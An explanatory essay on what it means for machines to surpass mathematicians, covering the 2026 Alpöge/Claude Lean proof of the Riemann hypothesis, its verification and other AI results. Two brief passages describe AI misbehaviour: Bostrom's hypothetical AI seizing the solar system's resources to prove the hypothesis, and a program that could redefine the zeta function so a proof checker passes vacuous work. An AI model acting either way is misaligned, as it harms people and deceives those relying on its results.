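# Could a computer surpass human mathematicians? What "better than a person" can mean

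## What would it mean for a computer to be better at mathematics than a person?

Mathematicians try to prove which statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects are true. Computers have done arithmetic for them since the 1940s, and in the last few years AI systems have begun to find proofs as well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found the proof working with the company's AI model Claude.

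Well-informed people still disagree about whether machines have overtaken human mathematicians, or ever could. Runge writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) that AI systems already outdo the best people at proving and validating results. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician who received the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, that July. The medallist thought that machines might need only two years to become "better than us at proving stuff", and five to overtake people in every part of mathematics. Proving results better than people and overtaking them in every part of mathematics are different standards, and a good part of the wider disagreement comes from people using "better" to mean different things.

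### Theorems, proofs and the machines that check them

A proof is an argument that starts from accepted statements and reaches its conclusion by steps that allow no exceptions. A short example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The primes that do divide it are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. A statement that has a proof, such as "There are infinitely many primes", is called a theorem.

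Every mathematical proof rests in the end on axioms, which mathematicians adopt without proof. One example, which the number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, is that two sets are equal if they have the same elements. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. Logicians call a system consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove something false. In a formal system, a theorem is any statement that has a proof, even if nobody has written the proof down, though in conversation mathematicians usually mean a statement that somebody has proved.

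Logicians study what computers can do in principle using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and time. Alan Turing described it in the 1930s as a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. It can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so if no Turing machine can do something, no laptop or data centre can either.

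Writing mathematics in full in a formal system is tedious. Buzzard estimates that expanding (x + y)² from the axioms takes about 20 lines. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, and the good ones take over much of the tedium. The most popular is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its users write in larger steps called tactics, which Lean translates down to axioms. A core program called the kernel then checks the result, and Lean's designers kept it small so that a computer scientist who doubted it could read all of it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that proof assistants are not themselves AI and recommends them for checking proofs that AI writes.

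People still have one job, which is to check that the statement in the code is the one everyone cares about. The Lean and Mathlib communities treated this as a separate item when they certified Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis itself concerns how regularly the primes thin out. There are 4 primes up to 10, 25 up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million. Around 1800 mathematicians noticed that near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up those densities as far as a million predicts about 78,628 primes, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that this estimate never goes wrong by much more than the square root of the number one is counting up to. If π(x) is the true count up to x and li(x) the estimate, then the hypothesis gives

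|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards (the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14…). At a million that allows an error of about 550. Bernhard Riemann's own version, from 1859, is about a function called the zeta function, and says that all its zeros, apart from some obvious ones, are complex numbers with real part 1/2. The closer the real parts lie to 1/2, the more regular the primes, as the Clay Mathematics Institute explains in *Riemann's 1859 manuscript* (2005).

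### Faster, more capable, fundamentally stronger

Runge supplies some useful notation. For a machine M, a statement T and a computing budget B, let p_M(T | B) be the probability that M proves T within B. The "Machine horizon" is then the set of statements that M can reach with at least some chosen probability p:

H_M(B; p) = {T : p_M(T | B) ≥ p}

Runge meant this for AI systems, but it serves for people too if the budget counts working time.

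A **faster** reasoner reaches the same results as another in less time, so it has the same horizon for a smaller B. Computers have long been faster than people at arithmetic. Buzzard (2021), in *Will Computers Outsmart Mathematicians?*, gives the example of 34873847634 × 2847238746.

One reasoner is **more capable** than another if, given the same limited time and resources, it gets results that the other does not. Its horizon at budget B includes statements outside the other's horizon at B.

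A **fundamentally stronger** reasoner can prove statements that the other could not prove in any finite amount of time.

A faster reasoner can prove more than a slower one when time is limited. If it is ten times as fast as its rival and otherwise identical, it does ten years of the rival's work in one year, so in any one-year contest it may well prove things the rival does not. Without a deadline, the rival could eventually prove the same things, so speed alone can never make a reasoner fundamentally stronger.

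Capability also varies by problem. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that some mathematicians are far better than him overall but probably couldn't prove his theorems in the same amount of time. By the definition above, he is more capable than they are on some problems and less capable on others. So a claim that a machine is more capable than a person needs either a stated range of problems or the stronger condition that the machine's horizon includes all of the person's.

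Litt also doubts that human time is a good measure of difficulty. Professional mathematicians, he says, would take longer over many olympiad problems than the students who compete in them. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* uses human time in its definition of a "vastly superhuman" AI. Such an AI can produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. That is a speed-up of more than 40,000 times in calendar time, and it would transform mathematics. But the definition only requires the AI to be faster, so a machine could meet it without ever proving anything that a patient person couldn't.

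None of these three senses measures understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers understanding as important as certainty, and says a proof should help us see why a result is true. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) thinks mathematicians have never agreed on whether their goal is to discover truths or to foster human understanding, because for a long time nobody could do much of one without the other. Baker favors understanding. A machine could surpass people in speed, capability and fundamental strength with proofs that no person can follow, and someone who shares Baker's view might not count that as better mathematics.

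### Better than whom?

A computer can easily outperform someone who is weak at mathematics, so most writers compare it with stronger mathematicians. Runge compares it with "the best human mathematicians". Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Nature* that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and others expect AI to make contributions at the level of the greatest mathematicians and beyond. If Litt is right, though, there is no single best mathematician, because different people are best at different kinds of problems. A program could then outscore every individual on a broad test and still do worse than the relevant specialist on every question.

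The whole profession is a much harder opponent, because it can send each problem to whoever suits it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a common fear of AI in these terms, as a rival working at volumes and speeds that no human team could match. (Its authors reject the picture. They doubt that a language model has the standing of a mathematician in the first place, and so whether it can be a rival to one.) Another candidate is the group of experts whose work the machine learned from, which is the opponent in the abstract for Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*

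A computer can also be compared with an idealised mathematician, an imagined human reasoner free from death, fatigue, shortage of paper and, in some versions, lasting error. The idea that a computer could be fundamentally stronger makes little sense without this comparison, because every actual person dies having proved a finite number of things. No actual person can reach a theorem whose shortest proof takes a thousand years to read, and a computer with unlimited time would beat them all for that reason alone. A Turing machine is already an idealised computer, so the fair comparison is with an idealised person.

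| Sense | Opponent | What a win would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | One person | Multiplying two ten-digit numbers before the person has written them down |
| Faster | One research mathematician | Proving in two hours what the mathematician would need ten years to prove |
| More capable | The best person | Proving, in a year, a theorem about knots that the leading knot theorist could not prove in a year |
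| More capable | The whole profession | Settling in a year a problem that all mathematicians together, given the same year, would leave open |
| Fundamentally stronger | An idealised mathematician | Proving a statement that a person with endless time and paper would never prove |

Timing the person and the computer settles the rows about speed, at least when the person's time is short enough to measure. No experiment can test the last row, because nobody can watch a person work forever, so the evidence for it has to come from logic.

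### Arora's definition

Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, proposed a definition in September 2025 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of young researchers and prizewinners. Skuse reports in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* that Arora defined a superhuman AI mathematician as a model that can, given time, prove "strictly more than the set of theorems humans have proven". Such a model could prove every theorem people have proved so far and at least one more.

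Arora's talk *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?* answered sceptics who, according to its abstract, believe that human-made training data limits AI and that results such as Gödel's theorem put up a barrier it cannot pass. Arora replies to the second belief that such results only stop a machine from settling all of mathematics, which people haven't done either, and that the machine "just has to be better than humans". This is right as far as it goes, because H is finite, and a proof that no machine can do everything is no reason to think that a machine can't do more than H. Arora also stressed AI's stamina, calling it "basically tireless" in a remark quoted in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025). Stamina is an advantage in speed and capability, but it isn't evidence of greater fundamental strength.

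The definition includes machines with no mathematical talent. A program could pick two 100-digit numbers at random and print their sum, with the column-by-column working as a proof. Each sum is a theorem, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁹⁹ possible pairs, so almost certainly no person has ever stated any of the sums it prints. Lean's library held about 70,000 theorems at the time of Buzzard's conversation with Quanta, and a laptop could print more sums than that in seconds. The program is therefore already better than people by a simple count of theorems. *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (Mols, 2025) suggests such a count when it describes a machine that "can prove more theorems than humans have".

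Skuse's stricter version excludes the sum-printer, which cannot prove Euclid's theorem, so its M does not contain H. But if the program also stored every proof people have published and printed them on request, it would prove everything in H plus a great many sums. It would then meet the strict definition and still be useless. Dropping the requirement to cover H makes the definition worse, because every mathematician who publishes a new theorem has proved something humankind hadn't, and would count as superhuman.

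So the definition has to include importance, and nobody has a formula for that. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes human mathematics as a "small ribbon" within the universe of all possible deductions, and poses as an open question what distinguishes it from the rest. In practice, mathematicians use open problems as a substitute for a formula. Solving one is the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting, as Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out. But this test only gives credit for answering questions that people have already asked, so a machine that invented a fruitful new theory would get no credit until it used the theory to settle an existing conjecture.

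The definition also compares what the machine *can* prove with what people *have* proved, rather than with what they could prove. A machine that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1900 would have gone beyond what people had done, but not beyond what they could do, because Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The sums show the same gap, since anyone with a pencil could do one in a few minutes. We can check what people have proved by looking in the journals. A comparison with what they could prove is closer to what most people want to know, but it depends on how much time they are allowed. Ten years gives something like the definition with the two-hour machine, and no limit gives the fundamentally stronger sense.

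Suppose a program runs for a month and produces a two-million-line Lean proof of a conjecture that number theorists have attacked for fifty years. Lean accepts the proof, and experts confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but nobody can say why the conjecture is true. Anna and Boris agree on all of this, and also that people would have found their own proof within another century. Anna says the computer has surpassed human mathematicians, because it did in a month what the whole profession had failed to do in fifty years. Boris says it hasn't, because people would eventually have proved the conjecture anyway. He would say the same if the program had taken only a week. If he judged by understanding instead, he would still say no until somebody could explain the proof.

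## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved, and how much of it was the machine's work?

Writers on AI treated the Riemann hypothesis as the standard example of a hard problem for a future machine long before any machine could attempt it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computing hardware to improve its chances. Williams recalls this scenario and quotes a more recent remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety advocate, who called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

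Few people expected a proof in 2026. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently guessed that one might come with AI's help in about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. These are seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. According to Williams, who reports both forecasts, Tao explained in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two areas that nobody had linked before. If so, a machine that only worked through known methods quickly would fail.

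### The August attempt

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a member of its staff who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. He left the mathematical choices to Claude. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents (other instances of Claude), which ran 2,400 commands, tested ideas numerically against known zeros and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

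Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude proved that at least 67.2% do.

Claude did so by combining other people's published results. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros that worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Several mathematicians later found ways to drop that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The combination uses a quadratic form, which is a rule that gives each function in a collection a number, like a squared length except that it can be negative. Zeros on the line produce directions in which the number is positive, and zeros off the line produce directions in which it is negative. Claude considered all these directions together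 and used two averages that it could calculate from the primes to find a lower bound for the number of zeros on the line.

Subagents then looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers to check whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, studied the proof, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper.

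James Maynard of Oxford thought that the result supplied the "new real idea" the problem had needed, but he saw "no pathway" from there to the hypothesis itself, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Even a figure of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can make up 0% of an infinite collection. For example, only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million are perfect squares, and the share shrinks towards zero as you count further. In this sense 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

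The August result is much less important than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is clearer evidence of what Claude could do without a mathematician's guidance, because Sumner could not have directed the mathematics.

### Alpöge's proof

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the archive as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

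The note includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks. The note starts from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, one about equations in remainders. An example is y² = x³ + 1, where two numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder on division by a prime p. The equation then has about p solutions, and under the simpler hypothesis this estimate is never off by more than 2√p. For p = 7 there are 11 solutions, so the estimate is off by 4, which is within the limit of about 5.3.

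Stepanov bounded the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one, as (x − 3)² has at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The usual way to find repeated zeros is to differentiate the polynomial. To do the same for the primes, you would need something like a derivative of a whole number, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

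The idea that Alpöge credits to Claude gets around this with theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a very symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. Claude proposed a chain of lifts, each doing the job of one more repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested using about √X lifts, or about a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

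*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an online atlas of the code, sets out how the rest of the argument follows:

1. The theta lifts, with a good deal of other machinery, put a ceiling on a weighted total over the primes. Once you subtract the total's expected value, what remains stays below roughly x^(1/2 + ε) on stretches of numbers as far out as you like, where ε can be as small as you like.
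2. A zero with real part 0.6 would make that total swing up and down by something like x^0.6. Far enough out, the swings would break through the ceiling. The same goes for any real part above 1/2, so there are no zeros there.
3. The non-trivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2. A zero with real part 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6, and step 2 rules that out. Every non-trivial zero therefore has real part exactly 1/2.

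Number theorists already understood steps 2 and 3 well, and the difficulty is in step 1. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a web of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with automorphic forms. If so, Tao's remark in March described well what a proof would take. Stepanov's trick and chains of theta lifts come from different parts of mathematics, and Claude found a connection between them.

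The same argument proves a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions related to zeta called Dirichlet L-functions. These describe how primes are distributed among groups such as numbers ending in 1 and numbers ending in 7. Mathematicians often use the name for broader families of functions, which Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover.

### What the Lean check established

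Nobody has to read 17 million lines to find out whether the theorem is true. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof that comes from an AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches them to the checks that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran:

1. Is the statement right? Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. It spells out which obvious zeros don't count, namely −2, −4, −6 and so on.
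2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled the archive without errors, and they all obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? A dishonest or confused program could redefine "zeta function" to mean some function with no zeros at all. Its final theorem would look right and would even be true, but it would have nothing to do with primes. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found that they match exactly.
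4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel checked every step, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

The last question mattered more than usual here because, as Maier explains, some of the code skips checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. A bug in one kernel could then have let a mistake through, but the same mistake would also have had to get past every other checker.

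No checker rejected anything, but some runs did not finish. Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted it in a little over three minutes. Five files exceeded another checker's step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

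On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They established that the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's three standard axioms and its rules of logic. This result doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof or whether Alpöge's note describes it accurately, but it also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in more traditional language, written by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein with the help of three AI systems. It is unfinished, and the draft of 22 November reduces the hard part of the argument to thirteen statements without proving any of them outright.

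The code soon became much shorter. Volunteers tried deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use, but that removed only about 8%, and what was left wouldn't compile. Then on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's team ran it through six kernels the next day, and all six accepted it. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) says that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. By Jay's rough conversion, a human-readable version would be less than 1,300 pages.

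### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second proposed proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been checking it for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and to show the proof to enough people before announcing it.

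Masullo had worked on the problem for twelve years and took a different route from Alpöge's. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) outlines it. In the 1950s André Weil found a formula that equates a sum over primes with a sum over zeros. Alain Connes recast it in 1998 as a "trace formula", but could only make that work for finitely many primes at a time. In the draft, Masullo tries to extend it to all primes, then measures functions in a coarse way so that only zeros in a narrow strip around the line contribute to the formula. If the strip can be as narrow as you like, every zero must lie on the line. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), Masullo's claim covers a wider class of functions than Alpöge's theorem, and Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps.

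About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) notes that omissions and small errors don't always invalidate a proof. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is also wary of the AI reports, because ChatGPT often raises serious-sounding objections to errors that are easy to fix. But in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Persiflage still doubts the draft, because of rumours since around 2017 that Masullo was claiming proofs of several of the hardest problems in number theory at once. Persiflage admits to never having met Masullo and tells readers to be very sceptical of this.

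Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad as describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", and Williams reported on 24 November that mathematicians were still working through it. So there is currently one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and this manuscript may or may not become a second.

### Did the proof go beyond what people can do?

Suppose first that Masullo's draft is right, or that Masullo can repair it. Then a person working without AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in about twelve years, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in six weeks. That would make them about a hundred times faster on this problem, but it wouldn't be evidence that they could prove something people couldn't. Even the factor of a hundred overstates their speed, because the six weeks don't include the time Alpöge had spent since his student days learning the relevant tools with this problem in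 mind, or the time spent building and training Claude.

If the draft fails, unaided mathematicians will have gone 167 years without a proof, and Alpöge and Claude would be more capable than the whole profession on this problem. That would be a strong win, though a little less so than "167 years" suggests. Scientific American observes that most serious mathematicians would never have tried, because they thought it a waste of their time.

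Neither outcome would show that Claude is fundamentally stronger, able to prove what people never could. Someone checking the Lean code at a minute a line, eight hours a day, would need about a century for the original but only about five months for Sernau's version, so the original's length mostly reflected how Claude and Alpöge had written it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but a patient person could check every step of this one.

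### Who did what?

Most of what is known about the work in October and November comes from Alpöge, who had an interest in how it looked. Anthropic made its stock-market debut the day before the announcement, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Alpöge calls the cynical view of that timing false. Torres notes that he also mentions a constraint on when he could announce, which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. The Lean check means nobody has to trust him about the theorem, but it can't show who had which idea.

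By Alpöge's account, he brought the plan to adapt Stepanov's method. He had been working in a simplified setting that combined two very different ideas, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then suggested the chain of theta lifts, one of dozens of moments that amazed him, and by the end it was far ahead of him. He says he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms the proof needed and couldn't have done that part alone. If this is accurate, Claude had the decisive idea and did most of the technical work, and Alpöge supplied the starting point and the direction.

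Some of the credit belongs to the AI of another company, OpenAI, which released several hundred AI-generated papers on 6 October, the day Alpöge's timeline begins. Häggström (2026) notes in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* that one of them proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker statement that keeps the zeros some fixed distance away from real part 1. Alpöge thanks the people at OpenAI and says he recognised one of their arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros.

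Earlier mathematicians made the largest contribution. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code supports this view, since according to Jay the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original archive. The rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean, so the archive's 17 million lines are not all new mathematics.

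Mathematicians disagree about what Alpöge should get credit for. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage replied that the alternative was to throw it in the trash, and that Alpöge wasn't claiming credit in the traditional sense. Persiflage first compared him to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement.

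Comparing August with November isn't a fair measure of Alpöge's contribution, because other things changed too. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August with a non-mathematician encouraging it, and succeeded in November while working with a number theorist. By then OpenAI had published its October results, and Alpöge may have had a better model or more computing power. Persiflage can't tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from such access. A fairer test would give the November model Sumner's prompt and everything in print on 6 October, with no help from anyone who knows number theory.

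## Where did machines stand against mathematicians by the end of 2026?

The Riemann hypothesis is a single problem, and a number theorist helped to solve it. To show that machines are more capable than mathematicians given the same time and resources, we would need more cases, including some where people contributed very little.

In February 2026 machines still looked weak. Eleven leading mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems. The results were mixed, and Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". Except for some of the doubts, everything else in this section happened later or in a test with a different purpose.

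### Tests with known answers

The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

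Probably no mathematician could match that score unaided, because the problems come from many fields and hardly anyone is an expert in more than a few. But a benchmark like this can't show a machine beating the whole profession. As Litt pointed out in the Epoch AI interview, each problem in it has already been solved by at least one person.

The format also helps test-takers. They know that each question has an answer within reach, whereas a researcher can spend years trying to prove a statement that is false. Only the answer is marked, so a correct guess gets full marks without a proof. If a question asks for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, you can add up the first few, notice that the totals are squares (1, 4, 9, 16), guess that the pattern continues and write down 10,000.

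### Three counterexamples

An open problem has no known answer to compare with, so the machine has to produce an argument that convinces people or passes a proof assistant's check. For each of the first three famous open problems that AI settled in 2026, the answer was not the one most people had been trying to prove.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can give five such pairs, if you put two equilateral triangles side by side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than n, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, it is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this by building arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ. According to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026),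 Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman verified the proof, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, so the gain is tiny until n is enormous, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ above 0.

People contributed little beyond the question. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Litt calling it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI that I find exciting in itself". The 18-page proof uses tools from algebraic number theory. Epoch AI explains that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".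 Several experts said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new ideas that also work elsewhere.

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close up, because nearby points always go to different places. The conjecture was that the map is then reversible everywhere, so that no two points at all go to the same place. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a map of three-dimensional space that sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

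- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the whole calculation in Isabelle, an alternative to Lean. They note that Alpöge announced the map and credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

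Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thinks it "highly unlikely" that a computer could have found the counterexample by trying one map after another. For a typical map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would all have to be zero, and each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao also sets out a geometric explanation that emerged after the counterexample was found. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. If the cubic changes only slightly, you can still tell which factor was the original linear one, so the map can be reversed within a small region. Surprisingly, this works in ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no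 fully satisfying explanation for why. The two-dimensional conjecture was still open when he wrote.

The third problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Jean Leray's work in 1934 left open whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the Millennium problems. In September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof within 88 hours of the first ones starting, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

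OpenAI's staff steered this work. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some looked for a proof and others for a disproof. After about 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to this one and showed them that solution. They also used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone, partly because OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

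Scientific American reported a complaint about the outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute's wording allows such a force, but many experts cared about the problem without one, and it wasn't clear that the method could work without it. By 20 November, the title of Tao's post discussing the Riemann proof included the words "unforced Navier-Stokes singularity", so this complaint may already be out of date.

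The size of the budget also weakens the Navier–Stokes result as evidence of greater capability. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the run probably cost millions of dollars. Nobody has paid 440 mathematicians to work together on Navier–Stokes for a year, so we don't know what they would have found.

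### 722 papers in a day

OpenAI's next release is better evidence, because most of its results were cheap to produce. On 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that computing at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

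OpenAI counted about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. But it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved only about 6% of those it tried. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That would pay a mathematician for between a week and a couple of months, which is very little time for a problem that other mathematicians have already failed to solve.

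Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of them. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics.

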